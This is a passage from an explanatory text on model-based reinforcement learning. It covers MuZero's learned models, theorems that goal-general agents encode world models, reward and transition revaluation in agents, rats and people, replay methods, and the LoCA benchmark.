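| Cross now | 0.81 × 9 = 7.29 | −5 + 7.29 = 2.29 |
| Wait one step, then cross | 0.729 × 9 = 6.56 | 6.56 |

The robot crosses at once and steps on a red panel. Its reward for danger is correct, but it can't predict where the danger will be. Value equivalence doesn't require the agent to learn the pattern of colours, though a real network might learn it anyway.

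### MuZero's three predictions

MuZero, the best-known agent with this kind of model, plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. Like TD-MPC2, it encodes each observation as a latent state and predicts the latent state that follows each action. As Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) explain in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, training adjusts the model to make three predictions:

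- the *reward* at each step, which training compares with the reward the agent actually received
- the *value* of each latent state, which it compares with the next several rewards plus a later value estimate
- the *policy*, which it compares with how often MuZero's own search tried each action

Training runs the model along a sequence of actions the agent took and corrects all three predictions at each step. It never compares the latent states with what the agent saw.

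To choose an action, MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible futures through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the current latent state and moves down the tree, always taking the action with the highest

Q(z, a) + c π(a|z) √N(z) ÷ ( 1 + N(z, a) )

Here z is a latent state, Q(z, a) is the search's current estimate of the value of action a, N(z, a) is the number of times the search has tried that action in z, and N(z) is the total for all actions. The constant c is about 1.25 in small searches. The predicted policy π(a|z) is called the *policy prior*. When a simulation reaches a new state, the search uses the value prediction to estimate the rewards that follow, then updates its estimates along the path. After the search, MuZero favours the action tried most often.

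The prior strongly affects which actions the search tries. Suppose the search has tried action A 15 times and action B once, with estimated values of 0.5 and 0.4. If the prior gives A 90% and B 10%, the formula gives A a score of 0.78 and B a score of 0.65, so the search tries A again. If the prior were 50% for each, the scores would be 0.66 and 1.65, and the search would try B.

### Accurate only near familiar behaviour

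MuZero trains its model only on actions that its own policies chose. Grimm and colleagues show that, with some simplifying assumptions, reducing MuZero's training error also reduces the model's error in proper value equivalence, but only for the current policy. Optimal planning would need low error for all deterministic policies. When they also trained the model on the value functions of stored past policies, the median score across 57 Atari games rose slightly but significantly.

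Training objectives like MuZero's, as normally used, also don't always recover the correct model and value function. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves this and proposes corrections. The paper also finds that a model which predicts a single next state can be enough for accurate values, as with the room worth 5, but that learning a calibrated model of the different possible outcomes still has advantages.

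He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured the errors directly. They trained 80 agents across three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. For a given state and sequence of actions, they compared the discounted rewards the model predicted with those the actions produced.

The model's predictions were nearly perfect only over short sequences, even for the policy that had gathered the training data, and the errors grew with length. He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and of four in the other two. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. They also tested models saved at one point in training on the same agent's policies from other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In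 the pole and landing tasks, early models made large errors about later, better policies, and an agent can't find a better policy by searching in a model that undervalues that policy.

To see how much this limits planning, He and colleagues let the agents search with and without the policy prior. They removed the value network from the search, so that only the model's predicted rewards counted:

| Search with the learned model | Pole | Landing | Breakout |
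|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prior | Works partly, far below a search with the exact model | Fails | Fails |
| With the prior, compared with following the prior alone | Better | Better | No better |

In the pole task, He and colleagues confirmed that the prior kept the search on sequences for which the model made smaller errors. MuZero plays well because its search rarely goes where the model is wrong, so its performance is weak evidence that the model is accurate in general. The complete MuZero played substantially better than its prior alone throughout training, but some of that gain may come from its value network. The researchers suspect that the model helps mainly by giving MuZero a more powerful way to represent values and policies. They caution that agents trained with additional objectives may behave differently.

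*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) trained MuZero to reconstruct observations from its latent states in two board games and three Atari games. It found that the dynamics network was inaccurate, and that how well the network learned was related to the complexity of the observations.

Training the model to also predict observations, or its own future latent states, should preserve details such as the floor colour. Anand and colleagues tested several such objectives with MuZero. On unfamiliar levels of 16 video games, MuZero did better than a closely matched model-free agent, and the added objectives improved it further. Planning and the added objectives helped less when a robot arm was given new reward functions. A model fitted to old rewards may lack details that new rewards depend on, but the modest benefit of the added objectives suggests that this was not the only problem.

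### What an agent with many goals must know

MuZero needs to do well on only one reward function at a time. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the policy of an agent that can pursue many goals determines an approximate model of its environment. "World model" here means only an estimate of the dynamics, although the term is used for everything from video generators to policies (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*).

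Their theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its dynamics never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state, takes a goal as input and doesn't choose its actions at random. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each of which the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. The number of subgoals is the goal's *depth*. Goals can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

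The theorem requires the agent's chance of success on every goal up to depth n to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, for example, the agent must succeed at least 90% as often as an ideal agent. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works or was trained.

The proof is a procedure for extracting a probability from the agent's choices. Suppose an observer wants to know the probability p that action a in state s leads to state s′:

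1. The observer gives the agent a goal with two alternatives. Under the first, the agent must begin with action a, then visit s and take action a there m times, with s′ following at most k times. Under the second, it must begin with a different action, b, and s′ must follow more than k times.
2. The agent's first action shows which alternative it is pursuing.
3. The observer repeats this with larger and larger k until the agent switches to the first alternative.
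4. If the switch comes at k*, the estimate of p is (k* − ½) ÷ m.

The agent can always return to s, so its chance of success depends only on p and on which alternative it picks. If p is 0.7 and m is 10, the chance of at most six successes is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so an ideal agent switches at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 0.65. With 100 attempts it switches at k = 70, and the estimate is 0.695. A less competent agent, with δ = 0.5, might switch anywhere from k = 6 to k = 8 in the ten-attempt version, so the estimate could be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

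Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model. In this third procedure, the observer derives a model from a policy and its goals.

### How accurate the recovered model is

The general error bound is

|estimate − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) ÷ ( (n − 1)(1 − δ) ) )

An extraction with m attempts uses goals of depth 2m + 1, so deeper goals allow finer estimates. For p = 0.7, the largest possible errors are:

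| Goal depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.048 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.015 | 0.046 |

An agent that achieves very deep goals only a tenth as often as possible must still encode fairly accurate probabilities. Rare events, such as some accidents, are an exception. At depth 201 with δ = 0.1, the error bound for an event with a probability of 0.001 is about 0.003, so even a very capable agent may not encode that the event can happen at all.

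The result requires goals that extend beyond the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals all concern the next step need not encode any probabilities, only which action is most likely to succeed. For example, if every action has the same chance of leading to s′, any choice is optimal whatever that chance is, so the agent's choice can't be used to infer that chance.

They tested a simpler version of the procedure in random environments with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. The average errors in the extracted probabilities were:

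| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Increasing goal depth beyond 50 hardly improved the estimates, probably because the remaining error was in what the agents had learned. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, yet the procedure still worked well on average. However, the researchers had built these agents to plan with a learned model. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from choices alone. It does not show that a trained model-free network would contain one, a claim that depends on the theorem.

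### Randomized agents and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. An agent that randomizes its choices can reveal less about p, because it can mix the two alternatives instead of committing to the better one. The theorem still holds if δ is below ½, but with a larger error. The proof fails at δ = ½ because an agent that tossed a coin between the alternatives would achieve at least half the best possible success rate and reveal nothing about p.

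The result also extends to agents that can't see the full state, even if every state looks the same to them. The goals in the proof have no deadline, so such an agent can achieve them by wandering at random until it happens to have made enough attempts. It only needs to know which alternative is more likely to succeed. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent may achieve one without being able to tell. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the true dynamics. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

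Much simpler goals are also enough. The observer can offer the agent a choice between one success and a run of failures. If the probability of success, p, is 0.3, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.34, so an ideal agent prefers them to one success. Four in a row have a probability of only 0.24, so the agent prefers the success. From these two choices alone, the observer can infer that p is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

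### The range of goals decides

In the MuZero experiments, a capable agent had a poor model, whereas the theorem implies that capable agents must have a good one. These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of capability. MuZero can earn a high reward without accurate predictions for actions it never takes. Richens and colleagues' agent must succeed at goals that involve every action in every state, so it must predict every common transition accurately.

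Likewise, the floor panel's colour is irrelevant to an agent that only delivers parcels, but an agent that must also be able to "step on the panel while it is red" has to encode when the colour changes. Similarly, if value equivalence requires a model to predict the correct average value one step ahead for every possible assignment of values to states, only the true dynamics satisfy it.

Real agents fall between these extremes. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that a suboptimal agent can't maintain any fixed fraction of the best possible success rate as goals get deeper without limit. The proof covers agents that choose actions deterministically from the current state and goal. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible on one stretch of a task does only about 5% as well as possible on 300 such stretches in a row.

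Lu and colleagues test one transition at a time. If the agent does well on goals that depend only on a particular transition, its choices must imply an accurate probability for that transition. If it does badly, an observer can't tell whether its knowledge or its planning is at fault, and could construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent.

In a maze of 625 cells, they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed this test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. An agent that planned with a model learned from random walks found near-optimal routes to the key and door, but often got stuck in loops when its goal was the pen and paper. An agent's model can therefore be accurate for some parts of its environment and poor for others. A practical drawback of the test is that the observer needs the true probabilities, or good estimates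 of them, to decide which transitions pass.

### Information the agent can't use

Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. To extract the model, an observer gives the agent a series of artificial goals, records its first action for each and does some arithmetic on the results. The agent may do nothing similar internally.

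A booklet with the quickest route between every pair of towns contains enough information to redraw much of the road map. If a bridge closes, someone with the redrawn map can cross out the bridge and find new routes, but drivers who follow the booklet still arrive at the closed bridge. A network that maps goals directly to actions could be like the booklet. After a door is locked, its weights still encode the old probabilities, and its routes through the door stay the same until further training changes them. The Sokoban network is a partial exception because it uses the movement rules in its weights to build plans, but those rules are also fixed once training ends.

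The theorem assumes that the dynamics never change, so it guarantees flexibility only about goals. Someone can give the agent a different goal when an outcome loses its worth, but a new goal doesn't convey that an action now leads somewhere else. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose a lamp and a fan always come on in the same step. To reach any goal in this environment, an agent only needs to predict that both will come on. If someone removes the lamp, the agent also needs to know whether the lamp was triggering the fan, and the transition probabilities don't contain that information.

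MuZero plans with its model before every move, so a corrected prediction could change its choice immediately. But its predictions are least reliable for actions it rarely takes, and it may need those actions after the environment changes.

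## Revising values when outcomes or paths change

An agent often has to act on a change somewhere other than where it learned of it. The delivery robot might discover at a customer's door that the customer has moved away, but it needs this knowledge at the depot, where it chooses its next route.

In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) divide the classic tests of this ability into two kinds. *Reward revaluation* tests whether an agent changes its choices after learning that an outcome is now worth more or less. *Transition revaluation* tests whether it changes them after learning that a state now leads somewhere else, for example because a barrier blocks a passage. In both, the agent encounters the change late in its route and then has to choose at the start before travelling the whole route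 again.

### One fork, three agents

Suppose an agent at a fork can go left to A and on to X, or right to B and on to Y. At X it opens a box with a reward of 10, at Y a box with a reward of 5, and the run then ends. The reward comes on the third step, so with γ = 0.9 going left is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and going right is worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05. Three agents have all learned to go left, but they store different things:

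- The *temporal-difference learner* stores the values 8.1 and 4.05 for the two choices at the fork, and a value for each later state: 9 for A, 10 for X, 4.5 for B and 5 for Y.
- The *successor-representation learner* stores the discounted visits it expects after each choice, and separately the reward in each box. For going left, it expects 1 visit to A, 0.9 to X and 0.81 to X's open box.
- The *model-based planner* stores where each step leads and what each box contains. It works out the value of both routes every time it chooses.

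In the first test, someone empties X's box. The agent starts a few runs at X, learns that the reward there is now 0, and then goes back to the fork. In the second test, both boxes are full, but A now leads to Y and B to X. The agent starts a few runs at A and B and then goes back to the fork.

| Agent | X's box empty: value of left, right | Choice | Paths swapped: value of left, right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
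| Temporal-difference learner | 8.1, 4.05 | Left (wrong) | 8.1, 4.05 | Left (wrong) |
| Successor-representation learner | 0, 4.05 | Right | 8.1, 4.05 | Left (wrong) |
| Model-based planner | 0, 4.05 | Right | 4.05, 8.1 | Right |

The temporal-difference learner lowers the value of X to 0, but each update changes only the state or choice that the agent has just left, so the value at the fork stays at 8.1. The successor-representation learner multiplies its 0.81 expected visits to X's box by the new reward of 0 and gets the right answer. In the second test, it learns that A leads to Y's box, but its prediction for going left from the fork still includes 0.81 visits to X's box. The planner combines the fork, the new step from A and the contents of Y's box, and gets both tests right.

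The failures depend on how far the change is from the choice. If the temporal-difference learner looked one step ahead and compared the stored values of A and B, it would pass the second test, because it has already corrected them. With one more state between the fork and A, it would fail again. A planner can choose correctly on its first try, while a model-free agent generally has to travel from the test state to the change before its choice can improve. Russek and colleagues stress that this difference is not one of learning speed.

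Even then, improvement can be slow. With a learning rate of 0.5, the temporal-difference learner's first trip to the empty box lowers the value of A from 9 to 4.5. The value of going left stays at 8.1 because the agent updated the fork before it updated A. The second trip lowers the value of going left to 6.08, and the third lowers it to 4.05, the same as the value of going right.

Swapping the paths causes a worse problem than changing the outcomes. As the agent keeps going left and getting a reward of 5, the value of going left falls to 6.08, 5.06, 4.56 and so on towards 4.05, but never below it. The stored value of going right is still 4.05 because the agent hasn't gone that way. An agent that always takes the higher-valued option will therefore go left forever, even though it has already learned that B is worth 9. The successor-representation learner has the same problem and needs some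 random exploration to escape it.

The planner's flexibility requires more computation each time it chooses. Here it has only two routes to check, but with four options at each of ten steps there would be more than a million. The successor-representation learner only has to multiply and add, and the temporal-difference learner just compares two stored numbers.

### Carrying the news back by replay

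An agent can also revise its values between choices. *Dyna-Style Planning with Linear Function Approximation and Prioritized Sweeping* (Sutton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2012) describes the Dyna architecture, in which the agent generates imaginary experience from its world model and applies model-free learning to it. Russek and colleagues note that the agent can also replay remembered steps. With enough replay between real steps, its stored values become about as good as a planner's.

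After someone empties X's box, replaying two steps is enough to correct the choice at the fork. With a learning rate of 1, replaying the step from A to X lowers the value of A to 0.9 × 0 = 0. Replaying the step from the fork to A then lowers the value of going left to 0. If the agent replayed the steps in the opposite order, the step from the fork would change nothing, because A would still have its old value of 9.

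An agent that picks steps to replay at random wastes most of its updates. Here it has six steps to choose from, two at the fork and one each at A, B, X and Y. It needs six picks on average to hit the step from A, then six more to hit the step from the fork to A, so the correction takes about 12 updates instead of 2. If the correction has to pass back through ten steps and the agent has stored 1,000, random replay takes about 10,000 updates.

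*Prioritized sweeping* is a method for ordering updates. Lecture slides by Chris Amato describe it as working backwards from states whose values have just changed. The agent keeps a queue of possible updates and puts those that would change a value most at the front. When X falls from 10 to 0, the step from A enters the queue because it would change A's value by 9. After that update, the step from the fork to A would change a value by 8.1, so it comes next. Nothing leads to the fork, so the queue is then empty. After the paths are swapped, the queue contains the two steps from the fork, and replaying both makes right worth 8.1 and left worth 4.05.

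Replay lets an agent learn from fewer steps in the environment but requires more computation. In one comparison, three methods learned to find a goal in a grid of 3,277 states. Q-learning took 531,000 steps in the environment and made one value update at each. Dyna took 62,000 steps, less than an eighth as many, but made about 3.1 million updates, almost six times as many. Prioritized sweeping took 28,000 steps and made about a million updates, fewer than Dyna in both cases. These agents were learning a task from scratch, so the figures don't measure how quickly they would respond to a later change.

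Planning time also depends on how long each update takes. *Planning by Prioritized Sweeping with Small Backups* (2013) explains that a standard planning update averages over every state that an action might lead to, so its computation time grows with the number of those states. The paper proposes a smaller update that uses the value of only one of them. Suppose an action leads to a particular state with a probability of 1%, and that state's value falls by 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action's value should fall by 0.9 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.09, and the agent can make this correction without looking at the other possible states.

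Replay can also spread outdated information. Suppose the agent has stored 50 steps from A to X and only 5 from A to Y, with similar numbers for B. If it replays all of them equally often, A's value settles near 8.6 and B's near 4.9, and the agent keeps going left. To pass the test, it has to replace the old steps with the new ones, either in its memory or in its world model.

The same technique works for successor representations. Russek and colleagues propose one version that recomputes its predictions when the agent has to choose and another that updates them offline by replay. If the agent replays each of the two choices at the fork once, it replaces the outdated destinations and passes both tests.

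Neuroscientists have used these ideas to explain why brains reactivate sequences of past experience. According to *Exploring replay*, Mattar and Daw combined Dyna with prioritized sweeping and proposed ranking updates by how much they would increase the agent's future reward. An update therefore matters if it changes what the agent will do. In the fork example, ranking updates one at a time would undervalue the correction to A. That correction changes no choice by itself, because there is only one way on from A, but the agent needs it to correct the fork. The ranking therefore has to consider the two updates together.

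*Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* found that people's neural replay of the available paths was stronger when the starting point had changed since the previous trial, a change that made a world model more useful. Replay of paths in a different environment was not stronger in these trials. These results fit the idea that people replay paths to plan, but the correlation doesn't establish that replay improved their choices.

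### What rats learn without reward

Psychologists tested for reward revaluation decades before these algorithms existed. In experiments by Blodgett and Tolman, which Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) review in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, rats explored a maze with no food in it. They kept entering dead ends and showed no obvious progress towards the goal box. When the experimenters put food there 3 to 11 days into the experiment, these rats had a clear advantage over rats that had found food there from the start but had not explored the maze beforehand. They had learned the layout before they had a reason to use it, which psychologists call *latent learning*.

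A temporal-difference learner would gain nothing from exploring without rewards, because all its values would stay at 0. A successor-representation learner or a planner can learn where each path leads and add the reward later. The basic experiment is therefore evidence against purely model-free learning in rats, but it doesn't distinguish between successor-representation learning and planning.

Later experiments varied how rats explored. Karn and Munn let some rats explore a maze for five days, ending each trial when the rat reached the empty place where food would later be. Others explored for the same length of time, but the experimenters removed them from wherever they were. Both groups later learned faster than rats that hadn't explored, but those whose trials had ended at the future food site did best.

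Menezes and colleagues think a successor representation can explain this, because its predictions depend on how the agent behaved while learning them. They simulated agents that explored for 50 trials without reward and then had 50 trials with a reward at the goal. Agents whose exploration had ended at the goal learned faster than agents that had wandered until time ran out. But the first group also repeatedly replayed staying at the goal, to imitate the time rats spend confined in a goal box, and some of its advantage may come from this replay. A planner might also show the effect if wandering left it with a less accurate map.

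Sutherland and Linggard trained rats to find a hidden platform in a pool. Before the training, they placed some rats on a platform in the right location, some on one in the wrong location, and some on one in a different pool. The first group learned quickly. The rats placed in the wrong location were slower at first than those placed in a different pool, but soon overtook them, evidently because knowing the pool helped once they had learned the new location. The initial delay may have a simpler cause than a successor representation. A platform lets a rat stop swimming, so the rats may have gone back to where they had last found one.

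### Devaluation and the effect of practice

Outcome devaluation tests whether behavior is goal-directed or habitual. It reverses the latent-learning experiment by taking away a reward instead of adding one. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food undesirable, perhaps by poisoning it. If the rat keeps pressing, it is considered to be acting out of habit. During the test, the lever normally delivers no food, so the rat can't learn from the new outcome as it presses.

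A temporal-difference learner would keep pressing a lever after the reward was devalued, even if it had practised very little. In some experiments, however, rats were sensitive to devaluation early in training and became insensitive only after extensive practice. One explanation is that animals have both a planning system and a system that uses stored values, and rely on the stored values once these become dependable, since planning is then rarely worth the effort.

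Extended practice doesn't always make rats less sensitive to a reward's loss of value. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed a lever for alcohol. Giving them alcohol beforehand, to reduce its appeal, cut their pressing sharply both after 50 training sessions and after at least 100. Some rats became less sensitive between the two tests, while others became more sensitive or didn't change.

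The evidence for an effect of practice in people is weaker. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, trace much of it to a study by Tricomi and colleagues, in which people pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack. After one or three days of training, participants ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it. Three later studies with similar or nearly identical methods failed to replicate this difference. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, which reports five failures to produce habits, includes an experiment in which people learned to avoid electric shocks. Longer training made them respond more overall, but it did not make them less selective when one of the shocks was no longer a threat.

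Two of the replication teams found that most participants didn't adjust to the devaluation even after only one day of training. They concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that extra training makes no difference. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected instead that the devaluation had failed. Participants knew they wouldn't have to eat the snacks immediately, so even someone with a full stomach could sensibly keep earning food for later.

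To test this, they replaced snacks with money, so that pressing the wrong key after the devaluation meant a loss. Of the 107 students in the main analysis, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The amount of training had no effect on how they responded to the devaluation, and most participants in both groups adjusted. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about the devaluation. The researchers also reanalysed data from the two earlier replications and again found more habit-like behaviour in people for whom the devaluation had worked less well.

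An agent that continues after a failed devaluation may therefore be pursuing an outcome it still wants. This weakens the evidence that the snack task produces habits, but it doesn't show that people have none. Participants could take their time, so deliberate planning could override a habit. In other experiments, people made habitual errors when they had to respond very quickly but chose correctly when they had more time.

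### Reward changes are easier for people than path changes

A devaluation test can't distinguish planning from a successor representation, because agents using either one pass it. In 2017, Momennejad and colleagues compared reward revaluation with transition revaluation in people, using a task much like the fork. As *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes it, participants first saw two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then saw only the last two images of each sequence, with either the rewards swapped (reward revaluation) or the final images swapped (transition revaluation). Finally, they chose between the two opening images, which they hadn't seen since the change.

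People adapted more successfully when the rewards had changed than when the sequences had, as a successor representation predicts. They still had some success with changed sequences, so Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine a successor representation with planning.

A planner could produce the same pattern if it learned about rewards faster than about paths. To rule this out, Momennejad and colleagues added *policy revaluation*, in which a reward appears somewhere the agent had previously avoided. Suppose B leads to Y or to a third box, Z. Z used to be empty, so the agent always chose Y. The agent then starts a run at Z and finds a reward of 20. A planner at the fork values going right at 0.81 × 20 = 16.2. A successor-representation learner predicts no visits to Z, so it still values going right at 4.05 and goes left. Only a reward has changed, so slow learning about paths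 can't explain this mistake. People in the 2017 study did find policy revaluation harder than ordinary reward revaluation.

In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 520 people, half of them high-risk drinkers. Participants navigated a virtual bar or apartment with ten states. They had 24 trials to learn the best path, then nine trials that began halfway along and revealed a change, and finally five test trials from the beginning without feedback.

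The main result held up, with the odds of switching to the new best path about 25 times as high after a change in reward as after a change in paths. In the apartment, low-risk drinkers switched after a change in paths no more often than they switched by mistake when the best path had stayed the same.

The result for policy revaluation didn't hold up. People adapted about as well to rewards in places they had avoided as to rewards in familiar ones, which an ordinary successor representation can't explain. Musial and colleagues suggest that people may have stored the number of visits they would expect if they chose at random. An agent that imagined turning to Y and Z equally often would expect 0.405 visits to each box. With a reward of 5 in one box and 20 in the other, going right would be worth 10.1, more than the 8.1 for going left. In the first four learning trials, everyone had to take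 each path once, which may have encouraged such a representation.

The rival explanation, a planner that learns slowly about paths, also predicts this pattern. Musial and colleagues favour the successor representation because it fitted the choices somewhat better and because people responded faster after path changes than after reward changes. If people had been planning, their responses after path changes should have been at least as slow. But they devised this version after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that the data don't rule out the planner.

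They had also expected heavy drinkers to rely more on a successor representation, as a subtle form of habit, but found no such difference. Both groups adapted less well to changes in reward in the bar than in the apartment, which suggests that they relied more on stored values in the bar.

People also seem to change their method when its predictions become unreliable. In *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, Kahn and Daw (2025) had 100 people choose between two islands and then between two boats at the chosen island. Between rounds, participants saw whether a randomly selected boat had treasure. A model-free learner can't use this information to choose an island, because it didn't reach the boat through an island. The information should affect a planner's choice of island only if the boat might be the better of the two at its island, and a successor-representation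 learner's choice only if that learner usually picks the boat.

Participants' choices showed both influences. The chances of finding treasure changed every so often. The successor representation accounted for about 60% of the combined weight of the two methods when the better boat at each island stayed the same, but its share fell to 34% when the better boat changed and old habits gave wrong predictions about which boat the participant would choose. The fitted values moved in this direction for 93 of the 100 participants, but these are not independent confirmations because the statistical model draws individual estimates towards the group average.

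### Wanting salt for the first time

In all these tests, the agent could learn about the new reward or path before it had to choose. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, removed this opportunity. They taught 12 rats that when one metal lever slid out of the wall, a squirt of intensely salty water into the mouth would follow. Another lever came before sugar water, and a third before nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

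The researchers then gave the rats injections that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a condition the animals had never experienced. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't increase, and they continued to ignore the third. They tasted the salt again only after this test, and their facial reactions were then mostly positive. Once their sodium levels returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its attraction.

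None of the three agents at the fork would have done this. Suppose each has learned that the salty water gives a reward of −2 and follows the lever by one step, so the lever is worth −1.8. The successor-representation learner and the planner both represent that the lever leads to salt, but they have also stored −2 as the reward for salt. That number won't change until they taste the salt in the new condition.

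The rats had to remember which taste the lever predicted, separately from how bad it had been, and evaluate that taste according to their current bodily state. A single stored value doesn't let them do either. If a lack of sodium changes the value of salt from −2 to 3, the lever's value becomes 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while the other levers keep their old values.

Revising values when an outcome changes doesn't necessarily require planning. *Reward Bases* describes an agent that learns a separate value for each type of reward. If the agent stores how much salt and sugar each cue predicts, it can change the weight on salt and immediately get a new total value for each cue. The design in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, which weights separate assessments of each plan, would work similarly. The brainstem and hypothalamus would set the weight on salt using information about sodium that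 they get directly from the body.

Robinson and Berridge use a different formula, from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. In their version, the body's state adjusts a cue's learned value by adding the logarithm of a factor κ to the stored reward. In the usual state, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a reward of −2 stays at −2. If κ rises to 100, the result is −2 + 4.6 = 2.6. Adding a number can make a negative value positive, which multiplying by a positive factor can't. But if the same κ applied to every cue, the sugar lever should have become more attractive too. The factor therefore has to be specific to salt, so the brain still needs information about which cue predicts salt.

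Sodium-deprived rats don't always seek salt immediately. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which the rats did not choose actions that had previously produced salt until they had tasted it again. In other experiments, deprivation immediately affected behaviour such as pressing a lever that had come to signal salt or drinking a flavour the rats had tasted with it. Robinson and Berridge think the difference depends on having a distinctive cue, because the cue itself can become attractive. On that view, being drawn to a lever that signals salt is easier than working out which action would produce salt. The sugar lever may also have helped by teaching the rats that a metal lever could be something to approach.

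The brain mechanism is also uncertain. Seeing the lever while short of sodium strongly activated the rats' reward circuitry, including the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not affect rats' appetite for salt, although shutting down the region itself reduced their motivation to get it. That experiment measured appetite for salt itself, so dopamine in that region might still help make a cue attractive.

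## Testing deep agents on a local change in reward

The planner at the fork kept its model in a table, so correcting the entry for one box left the other entries unchanged. Agents that work from camera images keep their models in neural networks, where predictions for many states depend on the same weights, so correcting one prediction can disturb others. Researchers have examined whether such agents can still pass a reward revaluation test.

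### Two exits and a one-way zone

The Local Change Adaptation test, or LoCA, comes from van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*. The environment has two terminal states, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. Around T1 is a small zone that the agent can enter but can't leave without ending the episode. The test then has three steps:

1. The agent trains from starting points all over the environment. Reaching T1 gives a reward of 4, reaching T2 gives 2, and everything else gives 0.
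2. The reward at T1 drops to 1, and every episode now starts inside the zone. The agent can learn the new reward, but it sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. The researchers freeze the agent's learning, start it outside the zone and see which end it heads for.

In one version, a grid of 25 by 4 cells, the discount factor is 0.97, so a reward loses half its value over about 23 steps. The agent should therefore head for T1 before the change and T2 after it, unless the other is at least 23 steps closer. Changing this one reward reverses the right choice almost everywhere, including in places the agent hasn't visited since the change.

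In the 2020 version, the agent resumed training across the whole environment after step 2, and the researchers evaluated it at regular intervals from then on. They measured its *regret*:

regret = Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ) Δ

Here fᵢ is the share of runs in evaluation i in which the agent reaches T2 within a time limit, and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. Suppose the evaluations are 1,000 steps apart, and the agent reaches T2 in none of the runs in the first evaluation, half in the second, and all in the third. Its regret is 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 steps. An ideal planner has a regret of 0, because it has worked out the new best route by the first evaluation.

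### Fast learners that can't re-evaluate

Researchers usually judge model-based agents by *sample efficiency*, meaning how little experience an agent needs to learn one task. To compare this with LoCA regret, Van Seijen and colleagues also trained each agent on the changed task from scratch. The table gives both regrets in thousands of steps. Sarsa(λ) is a model-free method related to Q-learning.

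| Environment | Agent | From scratch | LoCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Sarsa(λ) | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| Grid | Full planner | 7.3 | 0 |
| Grid | Full planner, with irrelevant information added to each state | 33.0 | 0 |
| Grid | Model that predicts one step ahead | 43.0 | 1.7 |
| Grid | Model that predicts five steps ahead | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| Mountain Car | Sarsa(λ) | 12.6 | 7.3 |
| Mountain Car | MuZero, best LoCA setting | 15.2 | 2.2 |

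Sarsa(λ) and the planner with irrelevant information learned the task from scratch at about the same speed, but only the planner could re-evaluate. Sample efficiency also depends on how well an agent explores and which details it has learned to ignore, so it may not show whether the agent can re-evaluate. The five-step model learned from scratch faster than the one-step model, but its earlier training didn't help when the reward changed.

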